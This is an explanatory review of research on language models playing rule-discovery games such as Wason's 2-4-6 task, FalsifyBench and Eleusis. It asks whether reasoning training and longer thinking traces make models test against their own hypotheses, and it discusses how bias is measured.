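# Do longer reasoning traces and reasoning training make language models better at testing their hypotheses and less biased?

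## Rule-discovery tasks, reasoning models and the measures of bias

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes a long intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. These models do much better at mathematics and programming than models that answer straight away. One possible reason is that the extra text lets them test a first idea by looking for evidence against it. Psychologists have studied whether people do this since 1960, often with a small puzzle about three numbers, and in the last few years researchers have given versions of the puzzle to language models.

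Studies have reached different conclusions. Some report that reasoning models succeed because they try to refute their own hypotheses. Others find that thinking raises success even though the models still look mainly for evidence that supports their hypotheses. A third group, using different tasks, finds that longer thinking leaves biases in place or makes them worse. These studies partly disagree about how the models behave, but they also use the same terms differently. "Reasoning" can mean a kind of training, a setting or a quantity of text, and "bias" covers several things that researchers measure on unrelated scales.

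### The 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to find it. The rule, which he did not tell them, was "three numbers in increasing order". Each student wrote down further sets of three numbers, with a reason for choosing each set, and after every set Wason said whether it fitted. He asked them to use as few sets as they could and to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it. If a student announced a wrong rule, he said it was wrong and let them continue, for up to 45 minutes in all.

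The example 2, 4, 6 suggests a much more specific rule than the correct one. The most common wrong answer at the first announcement was that the numbers go up in twos. A student who believes this and tries 8, 10, 12 is told that the set fits, and would get the same reply for any other set that goes up in twos.

Six of the 29 students gave the right rule at their first announcement, 22 gave a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. Ten of the 22 were right on their second attempt. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested language models on a similar game, reports that 21 of the 29 students eventually found the rule, so five more must have done so after two or more wrong announcements.

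The six tried 8.0 sets on average before announcing a rule, against 3.7 for the 22 students who got it wrong. They also tried different kinds of sets. Fifteen of the 22 never wrote down a set that conflicted with any reason they had already given, and 18 repeated the reason for their first set in the rule they announced.

Two students' record sheets illustrate the contrast. One of the six began with 12, 24, 36 and 8, 10, 12, then tried wider gaps (2, 6, 10), a reversed order (6, 4, 2), and irregular sets such as 8, 54, 98 and 1, 17, 23. She announced "ascending numbers" after nine minutes. Another student wrote 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5, and announced that each number is two more than the last. When told this was wrong, she proposed that the middle number is the average of the other two, then that neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount, then that a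 constant is added each time. These three rules are nearly the same idea in different words. She reached the right rule on her fifth announcement, after trying 1, 4, 9.

Wason concluded that very few intelligent young adults test their beliefs spontaneously when a problem does not look scientific. He also considered a kinder explanation, that students may have assumed only one rule could fit 2, 4, 6 because they were used to examination problems in which only one continuation of a number series counts as correct. This would explain many of the first-round errors, since many students recovered as soon as they learned that their rule was wrong. It explains less well why nine students announced two or more wrong rules, because by then they knew that several rules could fit. The experiment was small, and all its findings about successful testers rest on six people.

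### Positive and negative tests

Let H be the player's current hypothesis and R the hidden rule. A positive test is an example that fits H, and a negative test is one that does not.

Suppose H is "even numbers rising by two" and R is "any increasing numbers". The set (8, 10, 12) is a positive test. The answer is yes, as it would be if H were correct, so the player learns nothing about whether to keep H. The set (1, 2, 3) is a negative test. The answer would be no if H were correct, but it is yes, so H is false. A result like this, which is incompatible with the hypothesis, is a conclusive falsification.

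A negative test does not always refute H. The set (6, 4, 2) also breaks H, but it breaks R as well, so the answer is no, as expected under H. To refute a hypothesis that is too narrow, the player needs a set that fits R but not H, without knowing R. Wason advised taking a set that has already fitted R and changing it just enough to break the hypothesis.

If the two rules are swapped, H is "any increasing numbers" and R is "even numbers rising by two". The set (1, 5, 9) fits H, so it is a positive test, and the answer is no, which shows that H is wrong. Negative tests cannot show this. A set that does not increase cannot be even numbers rising by two, so the answer to every negative test is no, as expected under H. A player who had learned from the original puzzle to prefer negative tests would never find the mistake.

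*Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) describes the general case. H and R can be related in five ways, and the relation determines which tests can refute H. The table keeps H fixed at "rising by two" and varies R.

| Relation of H to R | Example of R | Can a positive test refute H? | Can a negative test refute H? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H lies inside R (too narrow) | any increasing numbers | No | Yes, e.g. (2, 4, 7) |
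| H and R partly overlap | three even numbers | Yes, e.g. (1, 3, 5) | Yes, e.g. (4, 6, 2) |
| H contains R (too broad) | even numbers rising by two | Yes, e.g. (1, 3, 5) | No |
| H and R share no members | decreasing numbers | Yes, every one does | Yes, e.g. (9, 4, 1) |
| H and R are the same | rising by two | No | No |

The case with no shared members cannot occur at the start of the 2-4-6 task, because the player already has one set that fits both rules. When H and R are the same, every answer agrees with H, and the player could only prove H by trying every possible set. Wason chose his rule so that players would face the case in the top row, and *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) builds its game for language models around the same case.

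"Seeking disconfirmation" can therefore mean trying cases that H says will not fit, or trying the cases most likely to prove H wrong. These are the same in the top row, but elsewhere they can conflict. Philosophers of science such as Karl Popper recommended the second.

How often do they conflict? Klayman and Ha give a formula for this. Let t be the share of all possible cases that fit R and h the share that fit H. Let z⁺ be the chance that a randomly chosen positive test refutes H, and z⁻ the same chance for a negative test. Then

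z⁺ = 1 − t/h + z⁻ × (1 − h)/h.

If the hypothesis covers about as many cases as the rule, so that h = t, this becomes z⁺ = z⁻ × (1 − t)/t. Positive tests are then more likely than negative tests to refute the hypothesis whenever the rule covers less than half of all cases. For example, if the rule and the hypothesis each cover 10% of cases and half of the cases under H fit R, a positive test refutes H half of the time, while a negative test does so about once in 18 tries. Someone who wants to know which stars have planets, or which people will develop a rare disease, is usually closer to this situation than to the 2-4-6 task.

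For this reason Klayman and Ha preferred the term "positive test strategy", meaning a rule of thumb that works well in many settings and fails badly in some. It fails badly in the 2-4-6 task because the hypothesis is much narrower than the rule. About one in six random triples is increasing, but hardly any rise by exactly two. Because H lies wholly inside R, z⁺ is zero.

They also describe an experiment by Tweney and colleagues that complicates the link between negative testing and success. Players sorted triples into two classes, DAX and MED. Triples that fit the original rule of increasing numbers were DAX, and all others were MED. These players made even fewer negative tests than usual, yet they solved the puzzle much more often. They formed a hypothesis about each class and ran positive tests on both, and a positive test of the MED hypothesis can reveal that the DAX hypothesis is too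 narrow.

So a high share of positive tests is not an error in itself. In this report, it counts as confirmation bias when the player needs negative tests to find the mistake, and judging that requires knowing something about how H related to R at the time.

### The I:C ratio and the share of positive tests

Wason measured how far a student had tried to refute an idea by comparing the sets of numbers with the student's written reasons. He divided the number of sets that were incompatible with the reasons by the number that were compatible. Work on language models still uses this measure, under the name I:C ratio, with incompatible sets called negative tests and compatible sets called positive tests. A higher ratio means more attempts at falsification.

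Other studies report the share of all tests that were positive. Converting between the two is simple. If a player makes I negative and C positive tests, the positive share is C/(I + C), and dividing top and bottom by C gives 1/(1 + I:C). A ratio of 1 is an even split. The 1960 results look like this on both scales:

| Students | Mean I:C ratio | Approximate share of positive tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
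| Right at the first announcement | 1.79 | 36% |
| Wrong at the first announcement | 0.24 | 81% |
| Right at the second announcement | 0.50 | 67% |
| Wrong at the second announcement | 0.19 | 84% |

The difference at the first announcement is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002). The evidence for a difference at the second is weaker and falls just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.08).

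The percentages are approximate because Wason calculated each student's ratio of negative to positive tests and then averaged the ratios, instead of pooling everyone's tests. For example, if one player makes three negative tests and one positive, and another makes four positive tests and no negative ones, their ratios are 3 and 0. The average is 1.5, which the formula converts to 40% positive, even though five of their eight tests, or 62.5%, were positive. Wason also scored each written reason against all the sets that came after it, so one set could count more than once. Jhaveri and colleagues pool the counts before dividing, which makes the conversion exact for their figures, while Bertolazzi and colleagues calculate the positive share in each game and average over games. Small differences between studies on these measures should therefore carry little weight.

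The ratio also changes by different amounts for equal changes in the share of positive tests. It rises from 0.11 to 0.25 when the share falls from 90% to 80%, but from 1.5 to 2.33 when the share falls from 40% to 30%. This affects averages of ratios and lines fitted to them.

A more basic limitation is that the ratio reflects which tests a player chose but not their results. In the worked example, (6, 4, 2) and (1, 2, 3) both count as negative tests, although only one of them refutes a hypothesis. Counting negative tests also requires knowing the player's hypothesis at each turn. Students wrote down their reasons, while language models have to state their current guess, and the experimenter has to assume that this guess is what guides the next test.

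### How developers train reasoning models

The best-documented method of reasoning training is in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). The company started with a base model, which had learned to continue text but had no special training in reasoning. It gave the model mathematics problems with definite results, programming tasks with test cases, and logic puzzles, all of which have answers a program can check. The model made 16 attempts at each question. A simple program rewarded correct final answers and gave an additional reward for putting the working between the required tags.

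The training algorithm then scores each attempt relative to the others. This score, the "advantage", is the attempt's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and, ignoring the reward for format, earn 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25, and the advantage is about +1.73 for the correct attempts and about −0.58 for the wrong ones. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make text like the high-scoring attempts more probable and text like the low-scoring ones less probable.

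Over 10,400 rounds of this training, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew steadily longer, although the reward did not depend on length. Both accuracy and length jumped when the developers doubled the maximum answer length late in the run.

The output of that first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was hard to read and mixed languages. For the released DeepSeek-R1, the company added several thousand examples of readable reasoning at the start of training. It also added a round of ordinary supervised training that included tasks other than reasoning, and a further stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers too. It then made smaller reasoning models by distillation, training small models to imitate the output of a large one.

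The reward for correct answers does not depend on whether the model tried to refute its own idea. The training questions also include all the necessary information, whereas a player of the 2-4-6 task has to decide what evidence to ask for. Reasoning training might still encourage falsification if attempts in which the model double-checks its work tend to end in correct answers. But developers did not train for falsification, so researchers have to look at the models' behaviour to find out whether training encourages it.

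### Training, thinking mode and trace length

Studies that ask whether "reasoning" helps may be varying any of three factors.

One is the type of training. Researchers compare a reasoning model with an instruction-tuned model, which is trained to follow instructions without writing a long trace first. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 make such a pair. The two have different weights and, given all the training stages above, differ in much more than whether they write long traces. If one runs more negative tests, any of those stages could be responsible.

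Another comparison uses the thinking mode of hybrid models, which lets a user switch the trace on or off while the weights stay the same. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, explain how this works in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. With thinking off, the software inserts an empty thinking section into the prompt, as if the model had already finished thinking, and the model continues with its answer. This comparison is much cleaner because only the prompt differs.

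Comparing a model with thinking on and off, however, isolates only the effect of the trace. With thinking off, the model still has the weights that reasoning training gave it, and earlier work that Zhu and colleagues build on found such models surprisingly capable even when the thinking section was empty. If switching thinking on made no difference to how a model chooses its tests, reasoning training might still have changed how it chooses them in both modes.

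A model can still write out its working with thinking switched off, and further training can increase how much it writes. On 90 AIME problems, Qwen3-8B wrote about 2,700 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer with thinking off. With thinking on, the three Qwen3 models in the study averaged 16,000 to 18,000. When Zhu and colleagues trained the 8B model further with thinking off throughout, its answers grew to 7,200 tokens and its accuracy rose from 17% to 43%.

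The remaining factor is trace length, the number of tokens the model produces. Many services let the user set a thinking budget, a ceiling on the trace, but the actual length can differ from it. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, requested ceilings of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens and measured how many tokens each model used. Claude Haiku 4.5 used 437, 575 and 620 tokens on average. GPT-5.1 used between 116 and 118 at all three settings, because the service that passed on the requests converted each ceiling into the same level of effort. The ceiling did not reliably limit DeepSeek-R1, and 79% of its traces at the lowest setting exceeded it. Since GPT-5.1's trace length barely changed, a study that compared its results across those budgets would wrongly report that extra thinking has no effect.

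Most headline comparisons of reasoning models with ordinary ones change all of this at once. Kraishan could hold the weights constant for Claude and GPT-5.1, where thinking can be switched off, but had to compare DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 thinking model with related models that were trained separately. A single table of results can therefore combine two different kinds of comparison.

### Three things called bias

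The 2-4-6 task brings out a bias towards one-sided tests, which the I:C ratio measures. Psychologists have also used the term "confirmation bias" for how people treat evidence they already have, such as explaining away facts that count against a belief. Klayman and Ha complained in 1987 that the term already meant different things to different investigators. A player could choose tests badly but interpret the answers well, or the other way round.

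A second group of studies measures how an irrelevant feature of the prompt shifts a model's answers. The best-known case is anchoring, in which people who have just seen a high number give higher estimates, even if the number has nothing to do with the question. Kraishan measured six such effects with 30 short stories about management decisions, each in a plain version and a version with the irrelevant feature added. The model picks an option on a numbered scale. The bias score is the average choice in the altered version minus the average choice in the plain one, divided by the distance between the ends of the scale. The sign is set so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people. On an 11-option scale, a model that averages option 5 on the plain version and option 7 with a high anchor scores 2/10, or 0.2.

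One of the six effects is called "confirmation bias". It is a shift in the model's answer to a story, and the model runs no tests and gets no feedback. A result on this effect therefore cannot confirm or contradict a result on the I:C ratio.

The last kind is a preference for an option because of its position in a list. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a large set of four-option questions with the right answer always at A, then always at B, C and D, and measured the bias as the gap between the scores for the best and worst positions. The gap reached 56.9 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B when the prompt included five sample questions with answers, and ranged from 2.2 to 8.1 points for GPT-5.2 depending on the prompt. Asking a model to think step by step shrank the gap in most cases, and the study describes thinking models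 as nearly immune. In the multiple-choice tests, the evidence for this comes mostly from DeepSeek-V3.2, because DeepSeek-V4, the only other model run with thinking on, had little position bias even with thinking off.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), however, four small models showed more position bias when they explained their reasoning before making a choice. The estimated bias grew sharply in three of them (from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B), and in Qwen3-8B it changed direction and became larger. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that reasoning models acting as judges favoured whichever answer came last, much more so on questions of human preference than on questions of fact. DeepSeek-V3, an instruction-tuned model, showed a similar pattern, so reasoning training is unlikely to be the only cause.

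These findings may be compatible. Thinking removed the position effect on questions with a right answer that the model could work out, and once it has that answer, the order of the options hardly matters. When the choice is a matter of taste, there is no right answer to find, and a longer explanation may just as easily support the option the model already favored because of its position. None of these studies tested this account directly. If it is right, the effect of longer thinking varies even for this simplest of the biases, and a result on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence about how a model will choose its next test in a game like 2-4-6.

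## The view that reasoning models succeed because they try to falsify their hypotheses

The most direct evidence on how reasoning models choose their tests comes from FalsifyBench, which Bertolazzi and colleagues published in June 2026. Twelve models played a version of the 2-4-6 task with words in place of numbers. Reasoning models generally won more games than instruction-tuned models, and the stronger ones ran a larger share of negative tests. Bertolazzi and colleagues call the capacity for negative testing the "primary driver of success". For this causal claim to hold, something about reasoning models has to make them test against their own hypotheses, and those tests have to be the reason they win.

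### How the game works

The hidden rule is always a broad category, such as "animal". The player sees three words from a narrower category inside it, such as "vertebrate", and so, like Wason's students, tends to start with a hypothesis that only a negative test can refute. The researchers took the categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of kinds, and picked 100 games that use five hidden rules: animal, artifact, body part, food and plant. They avoided numbers because the original puzzle was very probably in the models' training data.

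A game lasts up to 20 turns. On each turn, the player can either test three new words or guess the hidden rule. To run a test, it proposes the words, gives its current hypothesis and explains its choice, and then learns whether all three words fit the rule. A correct guess ends the game, while a wrong one only uses up the turn.

A second copy of the same model acts as the oracle, which is given the rule and answers the player's tests. The oracle also labels each test as positive or negative, using the player's hypothesis and reason to judge whether the player expected all three words to fit. Each model therefore labels its own tests, which a weak model may do badly.

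### Two games by the same model

The paper prints two complete games by GPT-5.2-Chat, its most successful player. In the game it won, the hidden rule was "body part" and the starting words were thermoreceptor, lateral line and third eye, all sense organs. The model's first hypothesis was "specialized sensory organs". It tried three more (electroreceptor, Jacobson's organ, ampullae of Lorenzini), and the answer was yes, which gave it no reason to change the hypothesis. It then tried retina, cochlea and neuron, choosing neuron because a nerve cell is not a sense organ. The answer was no, as the hypothesis predicted.

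On the third turn it narrowed the hypothesis to senses beyond the usual five and included a taste bud to test it. The answer was yes, so the narrower hypothesis was false. It guessed "sensory organs or sensory receptors", which was wrong. After one more test, with familiar sense organs, it tried heart, kidney and lung. These fitted too, and on the seventh turn it guessed "anatomical body parts" and won.

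The game is a fair illustration of the view, because a player who kept listing sense organs would never have found this rule. But the hypothesis the model stated when it tried heart, kidney and lung was nearly the same as the guess the oracle had rejected two turns earlier, so that rejection had already refuted it. The negative test helped by showing that the rule was broader and covered organs in general.

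In the game it lost, the rule was "artifact", meaning any man-made object, and the starting words were relay, primary coil and solenoid. The model broadened its hypothesis as more words fitted the rule. Capacitor, resistor and diode fitted, so the objects did not need coils. Gear, spring and pulley also fitted, so the objects did not need to be electrical. By the fourth turn its hypothesis was "tangible physical objects", which is too broad, so it needed a positive test, such as rock, tree and river, to refute it. Instead, the model ran another negative test with happiness, freedom and velocity, got the expected no, and guessed wrongly.

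It then tried rules about syllables and letters. On turn 12 it tested chair, car and computer under the hypothesis that each word contains an "o". The answer was yes, which refutes the hypothesis, because "chair" and "car" have no "o". The model nevertheless guessed this rule on the next turn, explaining that all three words contain the letter. The log labels the turn 12 test as negative, although the explanation suggests the model had expected all three words to fit.

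Nine of the 14 tests in the lost game are labeled "negative". So a model can run mostly negative tests and still lose if it runs them when they cannot help or misreads the answers.

### Success and falsification across the twelve models

GPT-5.2-Chat won 75% of its games, and GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning model whose weights OpenAI has released, won 68%. The best instruction-tuned model, DeepSeek-V3.1, won 41%, and the others won 33% to 35%. The stronger reasoning models also relied less on positive tests, which made up 27.3% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, 24.2% of GPT-OSS-20B's and 39.0% of GPT-5-Mini's, compared with 66% to 82% for the instruction-tuned models. This gap resembles the one between Wason's successful and unsuccessful students.

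Across the twelve models, those with a higher share of positive tests tended to be less successful (rank correlation −0.779, p = 0.003). A correlation of −1 would mean that ranking the models by their share of positive tests gave the exact reverse of ranking them by success.

The researchers also estimated how often a test conclusively falsified the current hypothesis, using GPT-5-Mini to classify how the hypothesis related to the hidden rule at every test. For almost every model, the hypothesis lay inside the rule in more than half of the tests. The rate of conclusive falsification was 59.2% for GPT-OSS-20B, 53.4% for GPT-OSS-120B and 49.5% for GPT-5.2-Chat, against 18.0% for Llama-4-Maverick, an instruction-tuned model. The correlation between this rate and the share of positive tests was −0.937.

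That last correlation is very strong, but it mainly confirms that the design worked, because the researchers built the games so that most refutations would come from negative tests. The link between refuting hypotheses and winning is weaker, since GPT-OSS-20B had the highest falsification rate but was not one of the two best players.

Two small reasoning models, GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, won 12% and 21% of their games, a lower share than any instruction-tuned model. This is evidence against the idea that reasoning training is enough to make a model good at this game. It is weaker evidence against the idea that falsification leads to success, because GPT-5-Nano refuted its hypotheses in only 26.6% of its tests, the second-lowest rate of any model.

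### The regression on individual games

Twelve averages cannot separate a model's way of testing from everything else that makes it strong or weak. The researchers therefore also fitted a logistic regression to the 1,200 individual games:

log(p / (1 − p)) = 1.955 − 4.148 × B − 0.123 × E + u

Here p is the chance of winning and B is the share of positive tests in the game, from 0 to 1. E is 1 if a human checker found an oracle error in that game and 0 if not. The last term, u, is a separate adjustment for each model, since some models may be better players overall.

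The ratio p / (1 − p) is the odds of winning. If the share of positive tests rises by ten percentage points, the logarithm of the odds falls by about 0.415, which multiplies the odds by e^(−0.415), or about 0.66. For a typical model and a game with no detected oracle error, the formula gives these values:

| Share of positive tests | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 7.06 | 88% |
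| 25% | 2.50 | 71% |
| 50% | 0.89 | 47% |
| 75% | 0.31 | 24% |
| 100% | 0.11 | 10% |

The predicted chance of winning is about 70% at GPT-5.2-Chat's average share of positive tests, close to the model's actual 75%. When 74% of tests are positive, the middle of the range for instruction-tuned models, the predicted chance is about 25%, lower than any of those models scored. If these predictions are right, the difference in testing is large enough to account for the whole gap between the two groups. This is probably the best statistical argument for the view.

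The same pattern appears within each model. GPT-5.2-Chat's share of positive tests was 20% in games it won and 50% in games it lost. For GPT-OSS-20B, the figures were 17% and 53%. Each model had the same weights in the games it won and the games it lost, so differences between models cannot explain these gaps.

Differences between games, however, might explain some of the effect. When the hidden rule was "artifact", most models won between 0% and 30% of the time, and they also ran their highest share of positive tests. When it was "animal", GPT-5.2-Chat won every game. The regression has no term for the hidden rule, so some of the coefficient of −4.15 may come from one category being both hard to guess and hard to think of negative tests for. Every model played the same 100 games, so it would be easy to add such a term and worth seeing how much of the effect remains.

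Timing is also a problem, because the share of positive tests covers the whole game, including tests a model runs after it has gone wrong. By then its hypotheses may only partly overlap with the rule, and running more positive tests is sensible. In a successful game, a negative test often leads to the right guess, and the game ends soon afterwards. Both effects would link positive tests with losing even if positive tests did not cause the losses. Counting only the first two or three tests of each game would largely avoid this problem, but the paper does not report such an analysis.

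The regression may also underestimate the effect of oracle errors, which it puts near zero, because the human checker looked at only one test and one guess per game. Most oracles agreed with the checker 85% to 95% of the time. If an oracle is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, a game with ten answers has a 65% chance of containing at least one error, but checking two answers has only a 19% chance of finding one. Many games in the "no error" group must therefore have contained errors, which makes a real effect harder to detect. Oracle errors probably affected the weaker models most, because each model got its feedback from a copy of itself.

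### When the hypotheses are the problem

Bertolazzi and colleagues themselves describe a failure that has little to do with choosing positive tests. Models spent a larger share of their turns in lost games than in won games on hypotheses that only partly overlapped with the rule. The difference was 27.0 percentage points for GPT-5.2-Chat, 22.3 for GPT-OSS-120B and 21.4 for GLM-5, a reasoning model that won 58% of its games. In won games, the models mostly moved from narrow categories to broader ones until they reached the rule.

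Many of the poor hypotheses were about the words instead of the things they name, as in the guess about the letter "o". The researchers searched for terms such as "syllable", "vowel" and "prefix" in every stated hypothesis. At least one such hypothesis appeared in 92.0% of GPT-5.2-Chat's lost games, 84.4% of GPT-OSS-120B's and 97.6% of GLM-5's. The researchers found no significant difference between lost and won games for GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B.

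Hypotheses about spelling may be more a result of a model's difficulties than their cause. A lost game can run for 20 turns, while GPT-5.2-Chat's wins took 5.6 on average, so odd hypotheses have much more time to appear in lost games. In the printed game, the model turned to syllables only after the oracle had rejected "tangible physical objects". Still, once a model is testing rules about letters, each falsification removes only one bad rule, and the model also has to think of the right kind of rule to win. Some of the stronger models reached the correct rule in games they lost, but dropped it or ran out of turns before guessing it.

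### What the comparison between models can support

Even if negative tests help models win this game, FalsifyBench does not show that reasoning training leads models to use them. It has no matched pairs, and no model played both with thinking on and with it off. All the low shares of positive tests that the paper singles out come from the five OpenAI models, which are all reasoning models, so some other feature of how OpenAI trains its models could be responsible.

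The required format may also have put the instruction-tuned models at a disadvantage. Players had to reply with only a structured record, and the sample record lists the proposed words before the hypothesis and the reason. A model that follows this order without a trace has to name its three words before writing any reasoning, while a reasoning model can first work through several options in its trace. If this matters, the results show the value of some reasoning before choosing, and an instruction-tuned model might gain much of the benefit from a format that asks for the reason first.

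The study cannot show whether longer traces lead to more falsification, because the researchers ran the reasoning models at medium effort and reported no token counts for the traces, even in the appendices. The top scorer, gpt-5.2-chat, may also have written short traces on many turns. Microsoft's *OpenAI gpt-5.2-chat (preview)* advertises fast chat with "adaptive reasoning", and OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Chat* identifies the model as the version of GPT-5.2 that ran in ChatGPT.

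Finally, the games reward negative tests by design, so a model with a fixed preference for them would do well. A good tester would choose between positive and negative tests according to the situation. The researchers could check whether models do this, because they know how the hypothesis relates to the rule at each test, but they report falsification rates for all relations combined. GPT-5.2-Chat's test with happiness, freedom and velocity suggests that even the best player sometimes ran a negative test when it needed a positive one.

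### Exploration in two other games

Studies of other games offer some independent evidence that models with reasoning training explore better. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) had five models play Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine two elements to make new ones. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and can discover up to 720 elements, but only about 1.3% of possible pairs produce anything. In 500 attempts, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 found 177 elements on average and DeepSeek-R1 found 85. Human players found 42, the instruction-tuned GPT-4o found 35, and two Llama models found 25 and 9.

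The researchers then compared what DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o wrote during the first 150 attempts, using another model to sort the sentences into seven types. DeepSeek-R1 wrote far more per attempt. It went back and forth between considering a pair and checking what it had already tried, while GPT-4o moved quickly to a choice. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step and reflect, and giving it hints about strategy, raised its score only to 43, which could be due to chance (p = 0.304). This suggests that the reasoning models' advantage does not come simply from being told to think, although the two models differ in many other ways.

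These results fit the idea that longer thinking helps a model explore, but they are weak evidence about falsification because a player of Little Alchemy has no single hypothesis to refute. The best move is usually to combine a pair of items that will probably work, which is closer to a positive test than to a negative one. DeepSeek-R1 also repeated old combinations less often than the instruction-tuned models did, so part of its lead could come from making better use of its record of past attempts, without any change in how it treats its beliefs.

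Pan and colleagues also examined the layers of Llama-3.1-70B, which process its input in sequence, to find out why ordinary models explore poorly. Information about how rarely the model had used an element was clearest at layer 2, and the model's choices were easiest to predict from layer 1. Information about how many new combinations an element would make possible was clearest only at layer 72. The researchers infer that the model chooses before it has computed which elements are most useful. If so, a written trace could help by turning the late layers' output into text that the early layers process at the next step. But the researchers did not run this analysis on a reasoning model, and strengthening the late signal in Llama did not make it play better.

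The card game Eleusis is much closer to the 2-4-6 task. In *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, Louapre (2026) describes a version he built at the AI company Hugging Face. A secret rule determines which cards the game accepts, such as "only red cards" or "alternate between odd and even". On each of up to 30 turns, the player tries one card, states the rule it currently suspects and its confidence, and decides whether to guess. The player loses one point for each turn of delay and two for each wrong guess. Fourteen models played 78 rounds each.

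One of them, Gemini 3 Flash, played at both a low and a high thinking setting, which allows a rare comparison of trace lengths within one model. At the low setting it produced about 1,000 to 1,400 tokens per turn and scored around 13. At the high setting it produced more than 15,000 tokens per turn after the first few turns and scored 14.0. The score understates how much better the model became at finding rules, because it also guessed more boldly at the high setting, which lost it points.

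The timing of guesses had a large effect on the results. GPT-5.2 Pro eventually found the rule in 97% of rounds, but it waited an average of 4.6 turns to guess after it had the right answer, and finished fifth. DeepSeek-R1 used many tokens but scored only 13.3, largely because it guessed too early. When models reported 80% confidence in a rule, they were often right only about 20% of the time. Long traces did not stop models from trusting rules they had not tested enough.

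Scores on one pair of rules suggest that models may prefer positive tests. Models averaged 25 points on "only spades" but 20 on "no spades", although the two rules are equally simple. "No spades" accepts three quarters of the deck, so a player can easily settle on a rule that is too narrow, such as "only red cards", and would then have to play a club, which that rule forbids, to find the mistake. Other explanations are possible, and Louapre did not analyse whether models chose cards that fitted their current rule. However, he recorded the rule and the card at every turn and had a program for turning stated rules into code. Someone could therefore count positive and negative tests in this game without relying, as FalsifyBench does, on a model's judgment of its own intentions.

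## The view that thinking raises success without more falsification-seeking

FalsifyBench compares models that differ in many ways, so it cannot isolate the effect of thinking. In a paper posted in April 2026 and later revised, Jhaveri and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by having three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models play a version of the 2-4-6 task with thinking on and off. All three won more games with thinking on, but ran a smaller share of negative tests. If the measurements are sound, thinking helps these models find hidden rules in some way other than making them more willing to test against their own guesses.

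### The number game and its scoring

The study covers eleven model settings. The three Qwen3 models, each run in both modes, make up six of them. The other five are two instruction-tuned models (GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct) and three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1).

Each setting included 80 test games, built from 16 hidden rules in four groups of four. Every starting triple fits all four rules in its group. For example, (−1, −81, −91) fits "all end with 1", "the third number is the smallest", "all negative" and "descending". This triple starts four games, each with a different one of those hidden rules, so nobody could reliably name the right rule without testing.

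A game lasts 45 rounds. In each round the model states its current guess at the rule, then proposes a triple and is told whether the triple fits the rule. It gets no feedback on the guess, and the game counts as a success if any guess was right. Wrong guesses carry no penalty, whereas in Louapre's card game each one loses two points. A model that guesses many different rules has more chances to hit the right one, even if its tests are poor.

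To classify a test as positive or negative, a second model translates the player's latest guess into a short Python function, which is run on the proposed triple. If the guess is "the gaps are positive and strictly increase", the function returns true for (1, 2, 4), a positive test, and false for (1, 3, 5), a negative test. If the code crashes, the second model gets the error message and tries again. A third model decides whether a guess means the same as the hidden rule. One of the researchers checked 200 decisions of each kind by hand and agreed with 98.5% of the test labels and 99% of the decisions about guesses.

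This scoring is more objective than the method in FalsifyBench, where a copy of the player judges what the player expected, but it doesn't account for intention. If a model proposes the rule "all prime" and then tries (7, 13, 91), mistaking 91 for a prime, the scoring counts this as a negative test even though it was intended as a positive one.

### The same weights with thinking off and on

The results below come from the plain version of the game, which gives no advice on how to test. The last column converts the I:C ratio into the share of tests that were positive.

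| Model | Thinking | Task success | I:C ratio | Share of positive tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 6% | 0.35 | 74% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 21% | 0.15 | 87% |
| Qwen3-14B | Off | 23% | 0.72 | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | On | 34% | 0.19 | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 33% | 0.50 | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 41% | 0.14 | 88% |

With thinking on, success rises and the I:C ratio falls by more than half in all three models. With thinking off, the models wrote fewer than ten tokens per turn on average, because the game's rules allow only a one-line answer. The comparison is therefore between a long reasoning trace and no written reasoning.

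Two of the other reasoning models did better on both measures than the Qwen3 models with thinking on. QwQ-32B found the rule in 50% of games with an I:C ratio of 0.36, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found it in 73% with a ratio of 0.66. The distilled Llama found the rule in 35% of games and the instruction-tuned Llama in 21%, but their ratios were close (0.32 and 0.37). GPT-4o found it in 11%, with a ratio of 0.25.

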